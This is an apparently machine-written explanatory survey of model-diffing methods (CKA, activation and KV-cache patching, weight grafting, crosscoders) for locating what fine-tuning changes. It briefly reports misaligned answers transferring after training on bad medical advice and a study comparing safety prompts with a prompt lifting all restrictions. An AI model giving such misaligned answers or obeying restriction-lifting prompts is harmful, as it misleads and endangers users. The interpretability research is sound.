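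The ranking therefore beat chance in all twelve model–task pairs tested, but the damage from corrupting random edges is puzzling. In GPT-2 Small, 400 random edges would include only about five of the top 400. If the model can do without the other 32,000 edges, corrupting a few hundred of them shouldn't reduce its performance by more than half. Perhaps corrupted values add false information, while zeros only remove information. In any case, the top 400 edges are not the only ones that can affect the answer.

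### How weak is the correlation?

Important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. The paper measures this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if one layer has all the importance and 1 if every layer has an equal share. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for EAP scores and was consistently higher for attention changes. The layers whose attention changed most were often not those with the highest EAP scores, and the paper concludes that change and importance are only weakly correlated.

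The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this claim. Its evidence is plots and the entropies, and entropies can't show whether two quantities peak in the same layers. Suppose the four layers of a small model account for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the change. If their shares of the importance are 0%, 0%, 30% and 70%, the correlation is 0.93. Reversing the order of the importance shares changes the correlation to −0.93 but leaves the entropies the same.

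A coefficient for a single model would also be imprecise. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant. Combining all 24 pairs of model and dataset would give a better estimate.

The same paper reports an experiment on forgetting. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. The researchers then froze the shared components and trained the rest of the model on the first task. Performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations tested.

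This suggests that changes to the shared components cause some of the forgetting. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can forget. The paper doesn't report what happens when an equal number of random components are frozen, or how well the partly frozen models learned the first task.

### Inherited machinery

EAP ranks the components that a fine-tuned model uses, whether or not fine-tuning changed them. For example, a base model might work out in layer 5 whether a review is positive, but then continue the review instead of naming a label. Fine-tuning might change only the last layer, so that it turns the result from layer 5 into the word "positive" or "negative". The two models would then differ only in the last layer, but layer 5 would still be essential to the task.

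Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) observed such inheritance in real models when they studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about several objects in a text. They found that fine-tuning can preserve and strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has. We should therefore expect a weak correlation between how much a component changes and how much it matters, even if the changed components account for the entire effect of fine-tuning.

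A better measure for that effect is how much of the difference between the models a set of components $S$ can restore:

$$\text{recovery}(S) = \frac{B(\text{base model with } S \text{ from the fine-tuned model}) - B(\text{base model})}{B(\text{fine-tuned model}) - B(\text{base model})}$$

Here $B$ is any measure of the behaviour. In the example, recovery is 0 for layer 5 and 1 for the last layer.

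### Swapping activations

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, in which two models process the same input and an activation from one replaces the corresponding activation in the other. As with stitching, this requires no map between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps hidden states between models one layer at a time and measures how the preference between a good and a bad answer changes. How to interpret the result depends on what is swapped. Swapping the entire residual stream amounts to stitching the models together at that layer, so a large effect at layer 20 may come from a change that fine-tuning made at layer 3. Swapping only the output of one attention module or MLP comes closer to isolating that module, although its output still depends on earlier layers.

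The choice of tokens matters just as much. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) compared a base and a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 on textbook summaries. On the paper's measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Replacing the base model's states for the summary tokens with the fine-tuned model's left its score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tried. Replacing its states for the tokens after the summary, at layer 12, moved its score to −0.50. Averaging over the summary's tokens would therefore have compared states that did not account for the difference in behaviour.

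Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found that which components matter also depends on the behaviour. For each token it processes, a language model stores a key vector and a value vector per attention module, which it uses when processing later tokens. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Loos and Eberle had the base model answer using the stored vectors of its LoRA-tuned version, and vice versa.

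Response habits, such as always answering in German, mostly transferred to the base model, and they mostly disappeared from the tuned model when it used the base model's vectors. Harmful tendencies also largely transferred. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the tuned model's stored vectors. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't transfer, so they depended on the changed weights while the model was writing its answer.

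Much of the transfer came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. CKA computed at one of those positions would completely miss a change, because centring removes states that are the same for every input. If CKA uses all tokens as rows, these few may have little weight. Models relied less on the stored vectors with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, so this pattern may be partly specific to light LoRA training.

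Combining two models can also produce behaviour that neither has on its own. In another comparison in *Represented but misread*, patching moved the base model to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for such disruption. The experiment transferred states between two addition problems, one with a carry into the next digit and one without, and tested whether that digit changed. The control transferred the other model's states for the *same* problem, so any change should come only from the mismatch between the models. Relative to this control, the effect on the digit failed the paper's prespecified checks, but with only 15 pairs of problems, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

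### Moving weights

Patching activations shows where a difference appears, but not which weights produced it. Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 3, and an unchanged head in layer 15 passes on the result. Copying that head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the new behaviour, but copying its weights has no effect because they are identical in both models.

Parameter grafting moves the weights directly. With a mask $\gamma$ that is 1 for the chosen parameters and 0 for the others, the combined model has the weights

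$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that a small, localised set of parameters can be enough to give a model a task-specific skill.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, apply the idea to single attention heads and MLP neurons in models trained to follow instructions. They found that components in shallow layers supply the new signal, heads in middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response. They mainly measure whether the base model's internal state moves towards a direction associated with following instructions, so their results are less direct evidence about the model's answers.

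Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so Sun and colleagues estimate the effect from

$$\sum_{p} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is how much fine-tuning changed parameter $p$ and $F$ is the internal measure. This formula explains why change alone is a poor guide. A large change contributes nothing if $F$ doesn't depend on that parameter, and neither does an important parameter that stayed the same.

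Moving one component at a time can miss changes that only work together. If a behaviour requires changes in both layer 3 and layer 15, moving either layer alone can give a recovery of 0, while moving both can give a recovery of 1. Where fine-tuning makes the important changes may also be partly accidental, since reinforcement learning on a single middle layer can recover most of the gain from training a whole model.

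### Comparing features with crosscoders

Activations and weights show where two models differ, but not what the difference is about. A crosscoder looks for individual features instead. In the version that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines, it learns one dictionary from the residual streams of a base model and its chat version. For each token, it uses only a few features, with strengths $f_k$, to reconstruct both models' states:

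$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_k^{\text{base}}$ has length 0, feature $k$ counts as new in the chat model. This label can be wrong because the base model may express the same concept through a combination of other features, and the training objective scores the two descriptions equally.

Later versions, such as the one in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), divide the dictionary from the start into shared features and features reserved for each model. When it compared Qwen and Llama, the paper found a Qwen-only feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism.

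Narrow fine-tuning may affect only a tiny part of a representation, so CKA could stay close to 1 throughout. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a crosscoder variant for this kind of fine-tuning, found a relevant feature in all ten test models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder in the comparison. A feature counted only if steering (adding or removing it while the model runs) confirmed its effect on behaviour.

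### Similar representations, different effects

Several studies outside fine-tuning also pair similarity scores with interventions. In *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026) trained four transformers to fill in missing database entries. The models started from the same weights but learned from different synthetic databases, made by the programs RelDiff, GRDM, PluRel and RDB-PFN. Dubey and colleagues then shuffled the links between tables in a real database to see which models used them.

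| Models compared | CKA in the later layers | Rise in loss after shuffling, first model | Rise in loss after shuffling, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRDM and RelDiff | 0.82 | 5.3% | 83.6% |
| PluRel and RDB-PFN | 0.71 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| GRDM and RDB-PFN | 0.41 | 5.3% | 3.4% |

The models in the most similar pair differed greatly in how much they relied on links, while those in the least similar pair barely differed. An untrained model's loss rose by 4.9%, so only the RelDiff model had clearly learned to use the links.

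Weight changes weren't a reliable guide to importance either. In the attention module that reads linked rows, the changes were spread almost evenly over the eight heads in every model. Yet one head in the RelDiff model accounted for about 40% of the damage from removing heads one at a time, where an even split would give 12.5%. Comparing whole modules was more informative, since this module had diverged more than the other attention modules in the RelDiff model. But it had diverged nearly as much in the GRDM model, where removing it had no effect. Dubey and colleagues trained only one model per type of data, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

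Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a language model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. In the middle layers, CKA divided the streams into two groups with similar representations. To test whether similar streams were interchangeable, they set two of them to zero and restored one. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. For streams 0 and 2, the figures were closer, at 81% and 75%. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which of two similar streams the model depends on more.

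### Two tests with weak controls

CKA seems to identify the layers that matter better in *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026). Usama and Chang used CKA to compare the states of 17 instruction-tuned models with and without a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that developers place before a user's message. They then replaced the states at the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 models, this changed the amount of code in the answers to ten programming questions more than the same replacement at the five layers with the highest CKA.

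Part of this result is automatic. If a layer's states are almost the same with and without the prompt, replacing them has little effect, however important the layer is. A fairer test would change the states by the same amount in both groups of layers.

The paper also concludes that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. CKA fell below 0.95 in 50% of layers for prompts that assigned a persona, but only 7% for safety prompts. Yet a linear classifier could identify the type of prompt at every layer with at least 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 21%. Later layers could use that information to refuse a request, but the patching experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it used only programming questions.

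Usama and Chang report that safety prompts and a prompt lifting all restrictions had almost identical CKA curves, and infer that both use the same pathways. But each curve only compares a prompted run with the run without a prompt, so two prompts can have the same curve even if they shift the representations in opposite directions.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found no link between similarity and importance in pruned models, but their study has a similar weakness. They set up to 60% of the weights in small language models to zero and used sparse autoencoders, the single-model counterpart of crosscoders, to check which features still had a close match. Then they removed features one at a time. In Gemma 3 1B, this changed the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for well-preserved features and 0.696 for lost ones. The two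 averages differed by at most 1.2% in any model.

These numbers are probably so close because they mostly measure the autoencoder's reconstruction error. To remove a feature, Borobia and colleagues replaced the model's state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which lost 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. They compared the resulting predictions with the original model's, so every measurement includes the effect of this loss. The Gemma autoencoder uses only 64 of its 9,216 features for any token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Subtracting the effect of a reconstruction with no features removed would show whether preserved and lost features matter equally.

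### What single features reveal

A few large changes and many small ones can produce the same CKA score. For example, a layer might have ten uncorrelated features of equal variance. If training replaces five and keeps five, CKA between the old and new layers is 0.5. CKA is also 0.5 if training alters all ten so that each keeps a squared correlation of 0.5 with its old version.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked such changes in a small 12-layer image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders on the CLS vectors at each layer and at many points in training. They counted two features as similar if the features ranked the test images in a similar order.

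CKA with layer 8 after the first pass through the training data showed only a general trend, while individual features from that layer followed different paths. Across the network, some features stayed in place, some spread over many layers and others moved. Those that moved mostly became detectable in earlier layers, and the average shift was about 2.5 layers where movement was strongest. At most 4% of the features from any one layer and point in training moved deeper. A drop in CKA at layer 8 could therefore mean that a feature had disappeared or that it was now easier to find in layer 6.

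Järve and colleagues trained their model from scratch and didn't test whether it used the features. Their method could show which features fine-tuning changes, but we would still need an intervention to tell which of them affect the model's answer.

### A worked sequence for one pair of models

Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version each have 32 layers, with one attention module and one MLP per layer. A researcher wants to know which of the 64 modules produce a new behaviour, such as refusing certain requests.

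1. **Screen the layers.** Compute debiased CKA between the two models at each depth, separately for ordinary text and for prompts that trigger the behaviour. Also compare the last prompt token and the template tokens separately. For template tokens that are the same in every input, use the distance between the models' vectors, because CKA is undefined there. Note where the models begin to diverge, not just where the score is lowest, since later layers inherit earlier differences.
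2. **Compare the updates.** From that depth onwards, give both versions of each attention module and MLP the same input, taken from the base model. Measure how much their outputs differ relative to the length of the residual stream. This separates changes in the module from changes in what it receives. Select the eight modules with the largest differences.
3. **Swap the candidates.** Run both models on new prompts, put the fine-tuned outputs of the eight modules into the base model, and calculate the recovery. Then do the reverse to see whether the behaviour disappears from the fine-tuned model. Check on ordinary text that the combined models still work normally. Finally, swap the weights of the same modules. If the outputs restore the behaviour but the weights don't, the modules may be passing on a change from elsewhere.
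4. **Test random modules.** Repeat the swaps with 99 random sets of eight modules, each with the same number of attention modules and MLPs as the selected set. If the selected set has a higher recovery than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. The size of the gap matters too. If the selected modules recover 70% of the behaviour and random sets recover 60% on average, the effect is spread over much of the network, and the similarity scores have done little to locate it.
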